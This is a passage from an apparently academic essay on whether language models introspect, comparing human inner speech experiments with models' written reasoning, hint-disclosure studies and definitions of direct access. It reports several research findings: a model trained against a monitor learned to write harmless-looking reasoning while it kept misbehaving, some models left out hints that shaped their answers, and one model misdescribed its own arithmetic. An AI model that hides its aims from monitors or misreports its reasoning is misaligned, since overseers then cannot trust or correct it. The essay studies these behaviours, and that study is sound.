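Changing people's words tests more directly whether they rely on them. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) did this with 78 Swedish speakers in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*. The speakers saw colour words and had to name the colour of the letters. If the word "green" appeared in grey letters, the right answer was "grey". The speakers wore headphones that blocked outside sound and played their own voice back to them.

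On four of the 250 trials, the software muted the speaker's answer and played a recording of the same person saying the other word, so a speaker who said "grå" (grey) heard "grön" (green), or the reverse. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. On control trials, where no word was swapped, speakers correctly repeated their answer 99.4% of the time.

When the recording came within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, speakers detected 32% of the exchanges, counting even vague suspicions that they mentioned only in the interview afterwards. With worse timing, they detected 55.5%. They failed to detect 91 exchanges in all, and responded to them in these ways:

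| What the speaker did | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Reported the inserted word | 35 |
| Corrected the supposed mistake, as in "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Gave the right word, but later said they thought they had misspoken | 27 |
| Unclear | 14 |

In the first three rows, the speakers believed they had said the inserted word. That is 77 of 91 cases, or 85%.

Critics put the detection rate at 73%. The difference comes from what one counts. Lind and colleagues dropped the 129 trials that followed a speaker's first detection, which left 155 trials, 64 of them detected. The critics' figure matches what one gets by counting all the dropped trials as detected, along with the 14 unclear ones:

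(64 + 129 + 14) / 284 ≈ 73%

In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015), Lind, Hall and colleagues say that people who have caught one exchange start looking for others, so later trials no longer show how people ordinarily listen to themselves. That seems right. They add that counting only each speaker's first exchange gives a detection rate of 38%, and that half of those exchanges were badly timed. But the 64 first detections in the same data must come from 64 different speakers, so most of the 78 speakers noticed something odd at some point in the ten-minute test, if only vaguely.

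The critics also pointed out that hearing a recording through headphones differs from hearing oneself speak, and that any voice might have had the same effect. These objections don't trouble Lind and colleagues, who are willing to conclude that speakers work out what they mean from their own speech, or from anyone else's if it is plausible enough in context. If so, people can treat words as their own because the words fit, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with the prefilled "bread" when the right concept was already in its activations. This is some of the best evidence from humans for premise 4.

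The experiment by Lind and colleagues supports Premise 1 less than it may seem to. They think their results show that people listen to themselves partly to find out what they mean. But in 42 of the 91 undetected cases, the speaker either corrected the inserted word or gave the right one and later described it as a correction. These speakers thought they had made a slip of the tongue, saying one thing while meaning another. Hearing "green" changed their belief about what they had said, but not their belief about the right answer. They could have got that answer by remembering the letters on the screen, so these cases don't show direct access to an intention either.

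The two Swedish words also begin with the same sounds, so the speakers could feel little difference between them in their mouths. Both words were possible answers, and Lind and colleagues expect that someone who named a picture of a cat and heard "mat" would not accept it. They think people may rely more on hearing themselves in conversation, where there is seldom one right answer, but this experiment could not test that. It also could not test inner speech, because headphones cannot replace a silent word.

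### Speaking silently while hearing a sound

When people speak, the brain uses a copy of its command to the mouth to predict the resulting sound. The auditory cortex then responds less strongly to the speaker's voice than to a recording of the same sounds. In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) accept that this gives the speech system "some privileged knowledge" that listeners lack, but they doubt that the prediction extends to meaning.

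Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, tested whether inner speech produces a similar prediction. Inner speech makes no sound, so they measured how it changed the brain's response to a real sound. Forty-two people watched a line move across a screen. When it reached a marker, they silently said "ba" or "bi" and simultaneously heard a man's voice say one of the two. In other blocks, they only listened. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the N1, a wave of brain activity that a sound normally evokes about a tenth of a second after it begins.

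The N1 was on average about a microvolt smaller when the silent syllable matched the one people heard. When the syllables differed, it was about the same size as when people only listened, so simply being busy with inner speech can't explain the reduction. The average difference between matching and mismatching trials was a modest 0.39 of a standard deviation, which implies that about a third of people would show no reduction or an increase. *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram*, which used the same task with 129 people, again found a smaller N1 when the syllables matched.

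People who are about to say "ba" silently may also expect to hear "ba", and this expectation alone might weaken the N1 response. To test this, Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, showed 70 people a syllable at the start of each trial and asked them to remember it, but not to say it silently when the sound came. Whether the sound matched the remembered syllable made no significant difference to the N1. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but does not rule out every version, because reading a syllable may create a weaker expectation than preparing to say it, and because the inner-speech results used for comparison came from different people in an earlier study.

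This work is a problem for premise 4. In Whitford's experiments, people's brains responded differently when they produced the syllable, while a written cue to the same syllable had no such effect. A prediction that comes from producing the word may be part of the difference between people's awareness of their inner speech and a model's reading of its own text. A model also predicts each coming token, but it does so for all the text in its context, whoever wrote it.

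The signal may also help people recognise their inner speech as their own. According to *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, its failure could explain why some people with schizophrenia hear their own thoughts as other people's voices. *A primer on corollary discharges* (2026) reports that abnormalities in the signal are especially pronounced in patients who hear voices, but this association doesn't establish that a faulty signal causes the voices. In 2014, *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* argued that the brain recordings available then did not support this kind of explanation.

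None of these experiments measured self-knowledge. Whitford and colleagues told people which syllable to say, so nobody had to discover what they were thinking, and a prediction about the sound of "ba" contains no information about a belief or a decision. Such predictions may also be less precise in ordinary speech. Lind and colleagues cite a study of speech aloud in which the dampening was strongest for a single vowel and weaker for faster and more complicated sequences. The results fit premise 2, that inner speech is a product of thought, because the experiments treat a silent word as the result of a command. But the results would fit equally well if the silent word were part of the thinking.

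### People who seldom talk to themselves

How much premise 1 covers depends on how often people talk to themselves. Whitford and colleagues cite an estimate that most people spend at least a quarter of their lives in inner speech. The estimate comes from *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008), in which Heavey and Hurlburt gave 30 students a device that beeped at random moments. The students were asked to note what they were experiencing just before each beep and describe it later in an interview. Inner speech occurred in about 26% of the samples.

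The 26% figure is an average across students who varied widely, so it doesn't support a claim about most people. The average would be the same if half of them never used inner speech and the other half used it 52% of the time. About 22% of the samples contained what Heavey and Hurlburt call unsymbolised thinking, which is a definite thought without words or images. Someone might wonder, without silently saying or picturing anything, whether a friend will drive to dinner.

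If these reports are right, people often know what they are thinking when they have no inner speech. Premise 1 could still be true, since it concerns only some thoughts, but it can't explain how people know these ones. Carruthers would have to say that people infer them from their circumstances and behaviour without noticing.

The beeper method also relies on self-report, whose reliability is in dispute. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* describes a long-running disagreement between Nisbett and Wilson, who distrusted such reports, and Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that they are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence. Heavey and Hurlburt avoid Nisbett and Wilson's most serious objections because they ask what was in a person's experience a moment ago rather than what caused it. But nobody can check a report of wordless thought against the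 thought, and a person might forget a few silent words by the time of the interview.

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, looked for differences in behaviour that would support people's reports about their inner speech. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech on a questionnaire with 47 who reported a lot. The first group remembered lists of words less well and found it harder to judge whether the names of two pictures rhymed. The groups did not differ in switching between tasks, which some psychologists had thought depends on silently reminding oneself what to do next.

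The differences in memory and rhyming suggest that the questionnaire measures something real, but they don't show that people in the first group have no inner speech. Some may use it without noticing, or find it less vivid. If they do have less inner speech, the argument from inner speech applies less to them, though they can presumably still say what they are thinking.

None of the tasks tested that directly. Researchers could interrupt both groups while they work through a problem whose steps are visible on a screen, and ask what they were just considering. If people with little inner speech answered as accurately as the others, that would suggest that people don't need to hear their own words to know their thoughts. If they answered less accurately, and their poorer memory for words didn't explain the difference, the result would support premise 1, which now lacks such evidence.

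## Whether written reasoning is a model's inner speech

Many current models write pages of reasoning that users never see. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could judge its sampling temperature in this hidden reasoning and show the user only its conclusion. They find such monologues "reminiscent of the introspective processes that humans report".

Hiding a model's written reasoning from the user changes what the user can check, but not how the model reaches its answer. It would therefore be strange if the provider's decision to show or hide that reasoning determined whether the model was introspecting.

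The hidden version also does no better on Song and colleagues' third-party criterion, because an outsider could still prompt the model. They add that a model would need a different procedure for answering, because it would have to produce and assess a sample before replying. Reasoning models already write before they reply, so that is no longer much of an obstacle. How the model uses the text seems to matter more than who can read it.

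### Text that does the work

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning text that is part of a model's computation from text that rationalises an answer the model reached in some other way. In Gemini's response, the elephant sentence is only evidence of the temperature, but the comments on that sentence's style may be part of the computation behind the judgement, if the model had not reached HIGH before writing them.

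Long multiplication shows more clearly how text can be part of a computation. To multiply 4,786 by 37 on paper, one first multiplies by 7, starting from the right:

| Digit | Times 7, plus the carry | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 56 + 4 = 60 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 49 + 6 = 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 28 + 5 = 33 | 33 | – |

Multiplying 4,786 by 7 gives 33,502. Adding 4,786 × 30, or 143,580, gives 177,082. Someone who writes down each carry and then forgets it has to look at the page to finish the calculation.

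A model can need to write down intermediate results for a similar reason. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. Each carry depends on the one before, so a model cannot work through a long enough chain of them in one pass through its layers. If it writes "carry 6", the next pass can start from that result. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a model's written tokens as external memory.

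If the 6 exists only on the page, the next step uses the written 6 itself, so a model that reads it is reading part of its own calculation rather than a sign of some other state. When asked what it carried, the model can copy the 6 and be right, without inferring a hidden cause from a visible effect. The argument from inner speech depends on the assumption that silent words are a product of thought. That assumption is false in this case, and the model knows its calculation more directly than it knows its temperature.

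Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and letting the model continue. If they change the carry of 6 to a 2, the first row becomes 33,102 and the total 176,682. A model that gives this total has relied on the written carry. One that still gives 177,082 has recomputed the carry or kept it in its cached activations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that doesn't rely on what it wrote. The model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change.

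### How often the text is needed

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a simpler version of this test that removes one written step at a time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. These figures may be too high. Barez and colleagues warn that the answer may change simply because a text with a missing step is unlike anything the model would normally write.

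Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined when a model's written reasoning first reveals its final answer, without altering the text. They trained classifiers to predict that answer from the model's activations partway through the reasoning, and had a second model look for it in the text so far. On fairly easy questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved gradually.

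They then compared how quickly the two accuracies rose as the text grew. A difference near zero means that the text and the activations changed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Written reasoning therefore seems closest to being the model's thinking when the problem is too hard to solve without it, though even then the model may leave some of its reasoning unwritten.

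Written reasoning could improve a model's answers even if the words themselves didn't matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which writing filler such as "..." before answering let models solve problems they had previously failed. The dots contain no intermediate results, but each one gives the model another pass through its layers. All the useful computation must then be in the activations, and a model that read its dots back would learn nothing about it.

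The same words can also be part of a model's working in one case and a false description of how it got its answer in another. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation of 36 + 59, a sum the model could do without writing anything. It combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it gave the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the 1, and left out the lookup.

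### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that human thinking can extend onto paper too, as in long multiplication. Their best-known case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has no memory problems, remembers where it is. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

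They don't say this of everything a person could look up. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: he always has it with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it without checking, and he wrote the address down because he had accepted it as true. They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. A model's context window meets the first two conditions better than any notebook. It meets the third less reliably, as the corrected triangle shows, and a prefill fails the fourth because the model never produced the text.

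Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that using something in one's thinking doesn't make it part of one's mind. They also hold that marks in a notebook mean something only because people give them meaning, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. This second point is harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model's activations have meaning of their own. Robert Rupert objects that human memory behaves differently from a notebook. For example, people remember words better if they came up with the words themselves, but a notebook entry is equally legible whoever thought of it. A model's context is like the notebook in this respect.

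Brie Gertler's *Overextending the Mind?* (2007) raises the objection most relevant to self-reports. Otto learns what he believes about the museum by reading his notebook, and anyone else could learn it the same way, which doesn't look like introspection. Gertler takes this as a reason to doubt that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, but one could instead conclude that people can't introspect everything in their minds. On that view, a carried digit that a model writes down could be part of its calculation even if the model could learn about it only by reading, as anyone else would.

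### Whether the text reveals what caused the answer

Even if written reasoning is part of a model's thinking, important parts may be missing from it. Researchers often test this by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

disclosure rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

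Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

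How often models mentioned a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They mentioned it 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, and 53.9% of the time when it gave a professor's opinion. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt included a false statement that the model had chosen the suggested answer in an earlier conversation.

The higher average does not show that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as a mention. Scoring the same responses with a second method, which relied partly on keywords, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since any change in a prompt can alter a model's answer.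 In those cases, the model had no influence to disclose.

Using a rough keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, although the prompt asked the model to select an answer and not to explain it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same experiment, found large differences between models. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A user who sees only the answers may therefore miss an influence that is explicit in the hidden reasoning.

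### What an unmentioned hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning text can leave out a hint and still be an accurate, if incomplete, account. In cases where small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, they replaced all the reasoning text with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the model had needed the text to reach the hinted answer. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it.

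They also generated many responses to each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B would mention it was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single responses are often just incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would produce nearly the same figure:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally gets one response, which on these assumptions would leave out the hint 87% of the time. For hints hidden in formatting or in data about the question, extra responses hardly helped. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but not that a response that leaves him out is a good account of what caused it.

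The missing information may already be in the activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained classifiers to predict whether a model would use a hint. Classifiers that used activations from before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read all the reasoning. A model that learned about itself only from its text would have no advantage over another model reading the same text.

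These experiments resemble Nisbett and Wilson's, in which students named a detergent and overlooked the word pair that had influenced them. People, too, leave out causes when they explain their choices. Barez and colleagues still defend a stricter standard for models, partly because training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its text. They cite work by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. This result is a good reason to be cautious about relying on the text, but it does not make a model's omissions different in kind from a person's.

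### Learning from several answers

A model could also learn how uncertain it is by comparing several of its own answers, as in the method by Lin and colleagues. Suppose a model answers a question about when a bridge opened ten times, and gives 1889 seven times, 1887 twice and 1890 once. A simple measure of similarity is the share of pairs that match. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 21 match on 1889 and one on 1887:

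agreement = (21 + 1) / 45 ≈ 0.49

If the answers had split four, three, two and one, the agreement would be 10/45, or 0.22. The model could report that it is fairly unsure in the first case and very unsure in the second.

The model's uncertainty shows only in how much the ten answers differ, since each may sound confident on its own. The text in this case is therefore evidence of the uncertainty and not part of it. That evidence can also mislead, because a model that has firmly learned the wrong date will give that date every time.

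Temperature also affects the result. Suppose each date is a single choice with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Two answers will then match 54% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the answers will match 83% of the time. The model would seem much more confident, although its scores for the three dates were the same. Correcting for this would require knowing the temperature, which Gemini had to guess.

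If a model writes ten answers to the same question in one monologue, it can read the first before it gives the second, and may repeat it. To get independent answers, it needs a separate context for each, perhaps through software it can call. A user can do the same by asking the model ten times. Having the model do this out of sight saves the user some trouble, but gives the model no better evidence than the user could collect.

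### Compared with inner speech

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares written reasoning to "thinking out loud", in which spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. This seems a better comparison than silent speech. *Introducing Brain-like Concepts to Embodied Hand-crafted Dialog Management System* (2024) recounts the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children first speak to others, then aloud to themselves, and finally in silence. A model's hidden reasoning resembles the middle stage. The user doesn't see it, but the company that runs the model can usually read every word, which nobody can do with a person's inner speech.

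Other people can also write part of a model's reasoning, which they ordinarily can't do with a person's inner speech. A developer can edit the reasoning or supply its opening words, and the model will process that text as it processes its own. The experiments with "ba" and "bi" suggest that people may also get a signal from the act of producing silent words, and it is unclear whether models have anything that serves the same function.

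Neither inner speech nor written reasoning is a complete record of thought. Some of the students who carried beepers described definite thoughts without words. Barez and colleagues point out that a model computes many things in parallel, while its text can follow only one line at a time. But written reasoning lasts longer than inner speech, and a model can return to the exact wording of a step thousands of tokens later, as a person can with notes on paper. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) notes that people easily become overloaded when they rely on inner speech for long or complicated reasoning.

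How much of its reasoning a model has to write down is also changing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), written with a team at OpenAI, reports that stronger base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique called recurrent depth, which improves a model's performance but makes it reveal less of its "thinking". It sends a problem through the model's layers several times before the model produces the next word. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. But a model that can do the whole multiplication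 internally no longer needs to write "carry 6". If it writes the words anyway, they may describe its calculation as inaccurately as Claude 3.5 Haiku described its sum.

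## Where the line between direct and mediated access could fall

Whether a model that rereads "carry 6" has direct access to its own calculation depends on what direct access requires. The definitions discussed so far draw the line in four places:

- The causal line: the report is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. This is Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight account.
- The route line: the state's influence on the report does not pass through sampled outputs. This is half of Lindsey's internality requirement.
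- The outsider line: the process is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation, as Song and colleagues propose.
- The source line: the report rests on information that by its nature concerns only oneself, as Zakharova requires.

In the diary case below, a woman writes "I can't face another week in that office", rereads it a minute later and concludes that she wants to resign. The delay is short because introspection concerns present or very recent states, so rereading an old diary would not count as introspection wherever one drew the line. In the inner speech case, she learns the same thing by interpreting a silent sentence. For people, "sampled outputs" means whatever they say, write or do. The outsider can read everything on the page or screen but cannot see inside the person or the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses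 whether models have access that a similar outsider, an observer with the same behavioural data, lacks.

| Case | Causal line | Route line | Outsider line | Source line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever read from a thermometer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Diary reread | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thought learned from inner speech | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature judged by style | Yes | No | No | No |
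| Temperature judged from the model's own token scores | Yes | No | Depends | No |
| Concept named before it is mentioned | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Prefill disowned | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Written reasoning reread | Sometimes | No | No | No |

The rows for the thermometer, the diary and the elephant case, where temperature is judged by style, are identical. Anyone who uses one of the four lines to call the elephant case introspection must therefore say the same of the other two. One could exclude the thermometer because a fever is not a mental state, but a temperature setting is probably not one either. The diary is harder to exclude, since a wish to resign is plainly a mental state.

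### The contested cells

Comșa and Shanahan might want to exclude reading a thermometer to learn that one has a fever. They add that an introspective report should draw on the model's internal activity at the time of the report. But a person who still has the fever while reading the thermometer seems to meet the equivalent condition. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that the definition needs a fuller account of the causal process, because it is easy to think of causal chains that shouldn't count. Reading back written reasoning counts only "sometimes" because the writing can misstate the calculation. A model that wrote 16 for the side of a triangle but then used 13 would misreport its calculation if it read back the 16.

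A model that judged its temperature from its own token scores would combine its internal expectations with the words it had written. This method still fails on the route line, because the temperature setting can affect later computation only through the tokens drawn. Song and colleagues say that a model would be introspecting if it inferred its temperature from internal configurations that an outsider could read only with a resource-intensive probe. An outsider may not need a probe here, since a sibling model's scores can work nearly as well. The method also works on other models' text, so it fails on the source line too.

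If the line depends on the route the information takes, naming an injected concept only partly counts as direct access. The opening "yes" can come from the activations alone, but the name usually comes many words later, when the model can also read its own earlier output. Lederman and Mahowald compare this gap between detecting and naming to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice something real and then make up an explanation.

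Detecting an injection may not count as direct access, even if the line is drawn by the source of the information. The model has only its own activations to go on, but at many layers Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. A signal that something is odd does not establish what is odd. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* questions whether such a signal has to be about the model at all, since it could be part of the model's representation of whoever is writing the text.

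The disowned prefill passes on the route line because Lindsey wrote the word "bread" himself, so no sampled output lies between the model's earlier activations and its judgment about the word. Lindsey did not test other readers, so it is unclear whether the model does better than an outsider. The case fails on the source line because Claude Opus 4.1 could accept a word Lindsey chose as its own choice.

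Inner speech is harder to classify if the line depends on the route by which a person learns of her own mental state. If a woman's wish causes her to say a sentence silently, and she learns of the wish by interpreting that sentence, the sentence looks like an output, even though it never left her head. But if she is adding up a bill in words, the subtotals are steps in her thinking, and it would be odd to call them outputs. A language model's sampled tokens are clearly outputs in the technical sense, even when the user never sees them.

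### The dilemma

In both the inner speech case and the elephant case, a state produces a sentence, and the person or model interprets that sentence to learn about the state. One can respond to this similarity in two ways.

Suppose that access is mediated whenever it passes through a sentence, and that mediated access is not introspection. Then neither the model reading its transcript nor the woman who learns from a silent sentence that she wants to resign is introspecting. Carruthers accepts roughly this result, since he holds that people introspect their inner speech but not the attitudes behind it. It is harder for anyone else to accept, because noticing what one wants by hearing oneself think it is close to what many people mean by introspection.

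Suppose that access through a sentence can still count as introspection. Then learning of a wish through inner speech counts, but so does learning of it from one's diary. Someone could accept this and say that people learn about themselves by whatever method works, but "introspection" would then mean little more than "self-knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and says that if people knew their own minds only in the way they know others', introspection strictly speaking would be impossible, because no process would be used only for one's own mind.

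The dilemma applies to only some inner speech. It excludes the subtotals and any thoughts that people know without listening to themselves. It can also be avoided, because the outsider line and the source line both separate inner speech from the diary. The remaining question is whether that separation is justified.

### Privacy

If the line depends on whether an outsider could match the woman, her silent sentence differs from her diary only because nobody else can hear it. Locking the diary would then make her access through it count as direct, and showing her inner speech on a screen would make her access through that speech count as mediated. Neither change affects how she learns about her wish. Privacy is a good reason to ask her rather than someone else, but it does not make her access direct.

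The source line depends on keeping other people's information out. It does not depend on secrecy, because the inner voice would still be hers if it appeared on a screen. Suppose the company that runs a model allows only the model's own tokens in its turn. (Anthropic's newest models already reject prefills.) The text in that turn would then concern only the model, and reading it might count as direct access. Reading a diary that only its owner could write in would count for the same reason.

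Zakharova can reply that introspection requires getting information about oneself in a way that one does not get information about others, and that a model takes in its own turn much as it takes in any other text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives another reason for doubt. Nearly all the text a model learns from was written by someone else, so the model has little reason to treat "I" as referring to itself. The paper suggests imagining the model continuing a Reddit thread instead of a chat, and asking whether the same words would still look like introspection.

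This reply seems right about present models, though training on chats may weaken its second part. But it makes the distinction depend on how the model or person takes in the information rather than on its source. A difference in how they take in information also remained in the comparison with inner speech, and it is harder to test than privacy or authorship.

### Checking the words against an earlier prediction

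Access could also be partly direct and partly mediated. When the woman rereads her diary, she may remember that she wrote the sentence as a joke. She can then check the words against her memory of what she meant, which a stranger with the same page could not do. If Lindsey's explanation of the "bread" experiment is right, Opus 4.1 does something similar with a stored prediction. People may also do this when they speak silently, since the brain seems to predict the sound of a silent syllable.

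One could therefore say that reading one's own words counts as introspection only when an earlier internal state helps to interpret them. This would exclude the elephant case as it actually happened and the diary of someone who has forgotten writing it. It would include the diarist who remembers the joke, which seems reasonable because she relies mainly on her memory to understand what she wrote.

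The proposal has two weaknesses. A prediction about the sound of "ba" contains nothing about a wish to resign, so the route may not cover the inner speech that caused the dilemma. The stored state can also mislead, as it did when Opus 4.1 defended a word it had not chosen. The mixed cases are perhaps more useful as a reason to classify the parts of a report separately. "The word was 'bread'" comes from the page, but "I didn't mean to say it" may draw on something that isn't there.

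### Directness as a matter of degree

Kammerer and Frankish avoid the choice by placing forms of introspection on a scale from direct to indirect. They imagine people who cannot detect their emotions directly. Instead, an unconscious system detects signs of anger, such as a raised voice, rapid gestures and other people's frightened reactions, and makes the person literally see red. The causal chain is as long as it is for the woman who sees her angry face in a mirror, and it even runs through other people, but the person experiences only the colour appearing.

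Kammerer and Frankish count this as a possible form of introspection, at the indirect end. It shows why a single scale may not be enough, because access can take many steps without requiring the person to reason. The elephant case is indirect in both ways, since the model has to reason about its sentence after writing it.

A scale also needs a unit. For reports by models, one candidate is the share of the information about a state that the report adds to the text before it. If S is the state, T the earlier text and R the report, then

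directness = I(S; R | T) / [I(S; T) + I(S; R | T)]

Here I(S; T) is the number of bits the text reveals about the state, and I(S; R | T) is the number the report adds for someone who has read the text. Suppose researchers inject one of four equally likely concepts, so identifying it takes 2 bits. If the model's opening words narrow the four to two, they reveal 1 bit. If the report then names the right one, it adds the other bit, and its directness is 0.5. When every word before the report stays fixed, as in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the text reveals nothing about which concept was injected, and any informative report scores 1. A temperature judgement scores 0, apart from chance effects in sampling the verdict itself.

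This scale works for injections but not for the states a model gets into by itself. Without tampering, a reader with the weights can work out the state from the text, so every report scores 0. Getting any other score requires choosing a reader who lacks the weights, and the score then depends on how good that reader is. The outsider line has the same main difficulty. The scale also sets no cutoff for introspection, which is no problem for Kammerer and Frankish but does not help someone who wants a yes or no answer about whether Gemini introspects.

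Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also says that his notion is "not binary", but he means that a system may be aware of some parts of its state and not others, or only in some contexts. A model could meet the requirement for direct access for one kind of state and fail it for all the rest.

### Several names instead of one

This suggests giving up the single word. Singh and colleagues write that introspection "is not a univocal notion", and separate views on which a system represents its own states as such from views on which it infers them as it would infer anyone else's. Naphade and colleagues similarly designed their benchmark to separate self-modelling from inference by an outsider and from simulating oneself in text, even if two of their four tasks do show the model earlier output. The cases in the table, together with the experiments on prediction,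 need at least five names:

- output reading: inferring a state from one's own text, as Gemini did
- disturbance detection: noticing that something in one's processing is unusual
- content identification: saying what the unusual thing is about
- intention checking: comparing a word with what one was going to say
- self-prediction: saying what one would do, without doing it first

The experiments with "bread" and with injected concepts give some evidence that detecting, naming and disowning are different abilities, since each responded to different changes. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds a thought experiment in which developers train a model to count the positions at which its activations have been duplicated. The model would probably become very good at this, but there would be no reason to expect it to get better at reporting anything else about itself.

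Stoljar's complaint about the liberal definition also applies much less to disturbance detection. He compares that definition to "bistrospection", any process by which a system represents local restaurants in a form it can act on. Aliens who mistake an Indian restaurant for a fuel store are bistrospecting, and so is someone who searches for restaurants on a phone, but studying one case doesn't help us understand the other. Disturbance detection is a better subject because its cases may share a mechanism, and researchers can check whether what they find in one model also occurs in others.

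Using several names for different processes narrows the question of whether a model does what people do when they introspect, but doesn't settle it. For example, one can ask whether people's knowledge of a slip of the tongue is intention checking without first agreeing on what introspection is. Similarly, Kammerer and Frankish invite critics who want a stricter meaning of "introspection" to read "introspection*" throughout, so that the research can go on as before.

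### The objection from ordinary self-regulation

Zakharova's last argument is against the loosest definitions of introspection. Even if introspection needs neither a lasting subject nor immunity to misidentification, she argues, a definition based on monitoring and control covers too much, because complex systems monitor themselves all the time. For example, people sweat when they are hot, and their immune systems respond to infections, without any introspection.

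Zakharova's main example is a heating system. Thermostats in each room exchange readings, adjust the heat and send updates to the owner's phone, while an AI assistant learns the best night temperature from the owner's sleep. The system represents its own states and uses that information to control its behavior. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that a thermostat's states are not mental. Zakharova replies that, on their account, the system need not represent the states as mental. The mechanism could therefore be exactly the same in a system that introspects and one that doesn't. If the thermostats' states happened to match a person's mental states closely, the person could "introspect" by reading them off a phone.

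The lightweight account's best answer is a condition that Kammerer and Frankish mention only briefly. They assume that introspective information is available to the system as a whole, and that the system can usually reason with it. The information that controls sweating is not available in this way, since people cannot consult it when they decide what to say. Gemini's conclusion about its temperature is available, because it is in the context window and can affect anything the model writes next. Most thermostats fail the condition because they have no general reasoning that could use their readings.

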